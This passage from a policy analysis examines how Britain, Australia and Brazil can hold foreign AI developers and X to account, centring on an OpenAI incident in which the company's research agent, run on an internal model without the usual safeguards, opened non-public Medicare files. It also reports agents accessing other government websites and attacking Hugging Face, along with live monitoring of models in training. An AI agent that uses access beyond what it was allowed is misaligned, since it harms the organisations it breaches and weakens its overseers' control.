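Whether the clause covers a developer does not depend on its having a London office. The 2018 rules already work this way for some foreign companies. They require cloud providers and search engines based abroad that serve Britain to appoint a representative in the country, much as the AI Act requires developers from outside the EU to appoint one in the EU. An office would matter more for enforcement, because officials could question its managers and seize its assets to pay a fine. However, they would get few answers there,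 since most of the people who supervise the models work in California.

The bill was not yet law in early December. On 1 December Downing Street said the government would pass it and propose one more amendment, which would commit ministers to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services.

### The Prime Minister's proposals

Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the MPs who chair the Commons' specialist committees. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It called this judgement highly uncertain. Burnham also told the committee that a recent cyber attack on the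 Department for Work and Pensions was "enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Investigations were continuing.

He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement called the Manchester Compact when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for it:

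- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle is closest to AISI's work, and turning it into law would give the institute what it lacked in September. For now, Burnham has only "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI may therefore become more useful to the companies before it gains more power over them.

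Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, wanted Burnham to go further. He argued in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that labs were unlikely to open up voluntarily, so Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here".

### Whether strict rules would drive the labs away

The usual objection to a demand like Harvey's is that Britain is too small a market to impose conditions. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose model of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones, so anything that slows their arrival harms its companies and its cyber defences. She gives the example of a flaw that somebody found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language used by perhaps 70% of websites. She also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model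 releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber security products, made the case more gently, warning against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness".

The 7% figure is weak evidence against a British AI law, because Britain did not have one when the companies held those releases back. Data-protection law may explain some of the delays, and companies often launch at home first for commercial reasons. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is better evidence of how stricter rules affect access. The most serious interruptions of 2026 came from Washington. Although no British regulator had acted, nobody in Britain could use Fable 5 in June, and AISI could not get Mythos 5.1 in September.

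Market size is a stronger argument. A company deciding whether to leave a country would compare its earnings there with what it might lose by staying, so fines based on worldwide turnover give it more reason to leave a small market than a large one. Suppose a developer makes 4% of its sales in Britain, a little above Britain's share of the world economy, and 20% in the EU. A fine of 4% of worldwide turnover would equal a full year of its British sales. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would equal less than two months of its EU sales. A threat to stop selling in Britain would therefore be easier to believe than Altman's warning in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU.

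Few companies would face the maximum fine, however, and any of them could avoid it by obeying the law. Obeying would add little cost if Britain asked for roughly what the EU already requires, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to prepare those documents and risk assessments anyway. The risk is greater if Britain demands something that no other government does, such as a long testing period before every launch. A company might then release its models in Britain a few months late, which would be less dramatic than leaving and harder for ministers to resist.

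People who warn that regulation will drive labs away also tend to confuse where a company sells with where it has offices. Rules that apply to sales give a company no direct reason to move its staff. If Anthropic closed its London office, it would still have to follow any rule about what it sells to British power companies.

Parliament could base rules on where labs do research, for example by requiring any lab with research staff in Britain to show AISI its most capable models, whether or not it sold them there. Such a rule would have covered Mythos 5.1, which a law about sales would have missed. But Anthropic could have escaped the rule by moving its few dozen London researchers or dismissing them, and American export controls might have stopped the company from sending AISI the model. Ministers have proposed no such rules, and the objection that regulation drives labs away would be strongest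 if they did.

Future investment falls between these two cases, because a company that keeps its present office can still put the next one elsewhere. When a company complains about regulation, as OpenAI did when it paused Stargate UK, ministers can't easily tell whether regulation drove the decision or the company is bargaining.

Narayan, like Smith, starts from Britain's dependence on foreign models, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He said in his October speech that if the state cannot control the technologies the country relies on, neither can the people it represents. Smith worries that Britain will lose access by asking for too much, but the events of June and September suggest that this can happen even if it makes no demands.

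A G20 agreement would weaken the objection considerably, because companies could not avoid the rules by favouring another large market. But it would need the consent of the American government, which in September wanted to see the models first.

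## OpenAI before Australia's parliament, and X in Brazil

OpenAI had an office in Sydney in 2026 when one of its agents got into an Australian government website without permission, yet the company reported this to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. It apologised and sent a witness to parliament. X, formerly Twitter, had no office in Brazil when the country's Supreme Court blocked it in August 2024, because it had closed the office two weeks earlier. X still obeyed the court, because the court was willing to cut it off from more than 20 million users.

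### OpenAI's presence in Australia

The Sydney office was for sales and support. OpenAI had registered an Australian company and begun hiring by August 2025, according to InnovationAus' *OpenAI to open first Australian outpost*, which named the Commonwealth Bank among the customers the office would serve. The office opened that December, and AdNews' *OpenAI opens Sydney office* (2025) reported that the company planned to add technical and specialised jobs later. OpenAI has also advertised for a salesperson to work with public bodies in Australia and New Zealand (*Account Director, Government*). Public reports don't make clear how many people work in Sydney.

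OpenAI's Australian agreements were mostly with companies. OpenAI announced that the retailers Coles and Wesfarmers had agreed to train their entire workforces with its courses, and that the Commonwealth Bank had agreed to offer the courses to a million small-business customers. It also signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, to plan a large computing site in Sydney. None of these deals appears to have covered reporting security incidents.

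OpenAI could reach senior officials before it had an Australian office. Emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet show a consultancy, Bourke Street Advisory, arranging for Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, to meet two of the department's officials in June 2025. Emails from the industry department, DISR (2026), show that by December somebody with an OpenAI address was writing directly to a group of officials, including at least one at the Treasury, and attaching drafts of the company's announcements. So by September 2026 OpenAI already knew whom to contact in Canberra.

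### The Medicare incident

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent, which used an internal model without the usual safeguards, opened non-public files on a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The timeline below relies mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

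| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 89 |
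| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 93 |
| By 24 September | Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, has told the public | 98 |
| 6 October | Kwon testifies in Sydney | 110 |

Nobody seems to have noticed the incident for about the first 55 days. OpenAI found it while reviewing its records after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It then knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to anybody in Australia. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported that Albanese said this had taken "way too long". But the government was responsible for the last nine days before the news reached his office, because Services Australia had OpenAI's email throughout.

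Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics. If so, OpenAI missed an easy chance to tell a senior minister about the incident in person, although it is not public whether Altman knew about it by then.

### No duty to tell

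OpenAI probably broke no notification rule. Australia requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as a minister explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers a breach, not on the one whose software caused it. California, where OpenAI is based, has required frontier developers to report certain grave incidents since January 2026, but to a state office, not to foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

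It is less clear whether the intrusion itself was a crime. HeadTopics' summary states that the agent broke no current law, but an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), calls the question open, which seems the safer description. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecutor would also have difficulty proving intent, because the main federal offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person who meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the intrusion until weeks afterwards.

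### The hearing in Sydney

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before anybody in Canberra knew about the incident. Australia asked Altman to appear before the committee, and OpenAI offered Kwon instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Public accounts mention no summons. An Australian committee can normally compel witnesses who are in the country, so it could probably have forced a Sydney manager to attend, but it has no practical way to compel a chief executive in San Francisco. Kwon was therefore not legally obliged to appear, but he had strong reasons to, because the government was deciding how to regulate OpenAI, which also hoped to win it as a customer.

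Kwon opened with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also gave as a reason that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. This is the best argument for a legal duty on developers to report breaches, because victims can't report a breach they don't know about.

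Kwon gave this evidence in public. Any evidence OpenAI gave the committee in private remains unpublished, and parliamentary rules forbid witnesses and members from disclosing it without permission.

### What the Sydney office changed

The Sydney office did not speed up OpenAI's notice. A local employee who knew whom to call could have saved most of the nine days the email took to move up through the government, and perhaps part of the month before it. In effect, OpenAI's security team acted as if the company had nobody in Australia. The company had placed people in Sydney to sell and to talk to ministers, but it seems to have had no procedure for involving them when something went wrong.

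By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was reporting intrusions much faster. The week before, it had told the New South Wales government about another one within 48 hours. Kwon credited live monitoring of models in training, which raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in a way it should not. The company had also decided to notify people before it knew all the facts. Neither change depended on Sydney staff. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, but it has not published the dates of those notices, which would show whether victims in countries with an OpenAI office heard sooner than others.

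The office does not explain Kwon's attendance either. He had sought meetings in Canberra before it existed, and he flew in from the United States to testify. Altman did not attend, although OpenAI had a Sydney office. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg refused repeated requests to appear before a British parliamentary committee in 2018, when Facebook had a large London office, and sent other executives instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* argued that Kwon's seniority signalled that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but that Altman would have attracted much more attention. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent executives to the same hearing, and Anthropic said it had found no incidents like OpenAI's. A parliament that is about to write AI rules seems able to attract witnesses without a scandal or a summons.

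Even without an office, OpenAI would have had a reason not to refuse, because its customers in Australia would have faced the publicity. An office might have strengthened that reason, since its staff there would have faced the publicity too.

### What Australia has done since

On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them.

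The proposal to tie model access to training would give Australia leverage that depends on where a company's computers are rather than where its staff work. It would cover few models for now. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI trained the model behind the June incident in Australia, and the government's refusal to exempt AI training from copyright law gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. The proposal might matter more if the computing site that OpenAI and NEXTDC planned goes ahead, but a company could use such a site only to run finished models.

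The government's own review produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers seem to have decided to go further. They announced a regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to report incidents rapidly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, only that the company had been careless.

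By early December none of this was law. The government planned to introduce a bill in 2027. It had not published the review's full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. OpenAI had faced no penalty. It had promised a task force with independent Australian members and help with the country's cyber defences. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it committed to working with the government on how developers disclose incidents. Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

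ABC News reported that the planned rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. They would therefore cover companies based on where they do business, as do the EU's AI Act and the clause on AI agents in Britain's cyber bill.

### X's withdrawal from Brazil

X's dispute began with orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, to block accounts that he was investigating for spreading false information and attacking democratic institutions. Elon Musk, X's owner, called the orders censorship, and the company refused to obey some of them. On 17 August 2024 X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office immediately because Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The service remained available to Brazilian users.

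This left the court with nobody in Brazil to receive its orders. Brazilian company law requires foreign companies operating in the country to keep a representative there who is authorized to receive court documents. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to appoint one. X did not, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the service throughout Brazil. Five judges, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the order three days later.

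Moraes also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX, on the ground that Starlink and X formed a single economic group. In mid-September he had about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) transferred to the state to cover X's unpaid fines, 11 million from Starlink and the rest from X. Starlink objected that it was a separate company with no part in the dispute. It had at first refused to block X for its own customers, but gave way within days. Starlink needed a licence from Brazil's telecoms regulator to operate, so it could have lost its whole Brazilian business if it had kept refusing.

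On 20 September X told the court that it had reappointed the woman who had been its representative before the office closed. X also blocked the accounts in dispute and paid further fines, bringing the total to about 28.6 million reais, or a little over $5 million. Moraes allowed the service to return on 8 October.

### Which lever worked

The block best explains why X gave in. The fines were small for a company of its size, and the seizure settled most of them without X's cooperation. But X was still offline, and users were moving to competitors such as Bluesky, which gained more than two million accounts within days, mostly from Brazil. X accepted the conditions for coming back after three weeks.

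The timing does not completely separate the two pressures, because X appointed its representative a week after losing the money. Musk may also have wanted to protect Starlink from further seizures. But the judge had power over Starlink only because it did business in Brazil, so this pressure also came from controlling access to a market that Starlink needed.

Appointing the representative gave the court someone who could receive its next order and answer for the company, though it did not make X more willing to obey. X had closed its office to put its staff out of reach, but because it was required to have a representative, the closure gave the court an additional legal ground for blocking the service. X could have kept its Brazilian representative and continued to fight the orders in court, though this would have left her exposed.

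### How far the lesson applies to AI developers

A government could block ChatGPT's website and app much as Brazil blocked X, and in 2023 Italy got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT without blocking it. Many people, however, use models that their bank or hospital has built into its own software, often buying access through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Internet providers cannot easily block that traffic, because it runs between data centres and uses the same addresses as thousands of unrelated services.

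A court that wanted to cut off a developer completely would have to order the cloud companies to stop supplying its models to customers in the country. They would probably obey, as Starlink did, since they have local subsidiaries, data centres and large contracts to protect. This makes a developer that sells through the clouds easier to reach than X was, but the order would do serious harm to local businesses. Brazil's block on X deprived people of a place to post, whereas cutting off Claude could stop hospitals' and banks' own products from working, and they would complain to ministers rather than to Anthropic. A partial ban, such as one on new contracts or government purchases, would do less damage at home and would be a more credible threat. Developers would still fear it, because a customer who has moved to a competitor's model may not return.

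The threat of a block also works better for some demands than for others. Moraes wanted X to hide particular accounts from Brazilian users, which X could do in a day. Australia's complaint concerned an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally. A threat to OpenAI's Australian sales could make the company report the next incident quickly, and perhaps pay for monitoring, but a block in Australia could not have stopped this one, because the model was not on sale anywhere.

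Australia might gain more from requiring companies to name a representative than from threatening to block them. If OpenAI had been obliged to have someone responsible for contacting the national cyber authorities, its warning would probably not have gone to a public inbox. Giving companies one official address that somebody monitors day and night could also have saved most of the nine lost days. Neither remedy would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed.

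### The danger to local staff

The main objection to rules that require local staff is that they give a government people to threaten. X made this argument about Brazil, and the clearest documented case comes from Russia, which passed a law in July 2021 requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that, just before the parliamentary election in September 2021, agents had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have an app taken down within 24 hours or go to prison. Supporters of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app to coordinate votes against the ruling party. Google moved the executive to a hotel, but the agents found her there, and the company removed the app within hours.

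Google had opened its Moscow office long before the 2021 law, so the law was not the reason she was there. But the case shows why a government might want such a law. The threat worked because it was aimed at a person, who faced prison rather than a business loss. Such rules look very different in a country with independent courts, though X would dispute that Brazil's were independent. An office opened under one government may also still be there under the next.

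Governments can reduce the danger while keeping the requirement. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that internet platforms operating in the country must have a representative there that is a legal entity, not an individual. The EU allows a non-European developer to appoint a law firm as its representative. Governments can then penalize the company through its money and its access to the market. The protection is incomplete, since police can still arrest a firm's directors, but lawyers who take on the role do so by choice and should be less surprised than a sales manager by a court order.

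Australia has not proposed requiring developers to keep staff in the country. The "failure to prevent" offence, as the review described it, would apply to the company. Whether its managers could also be liable will depend on the 2027 bill, and this matters more to OpenAI's employees in Sydney than to those in San Francisco.
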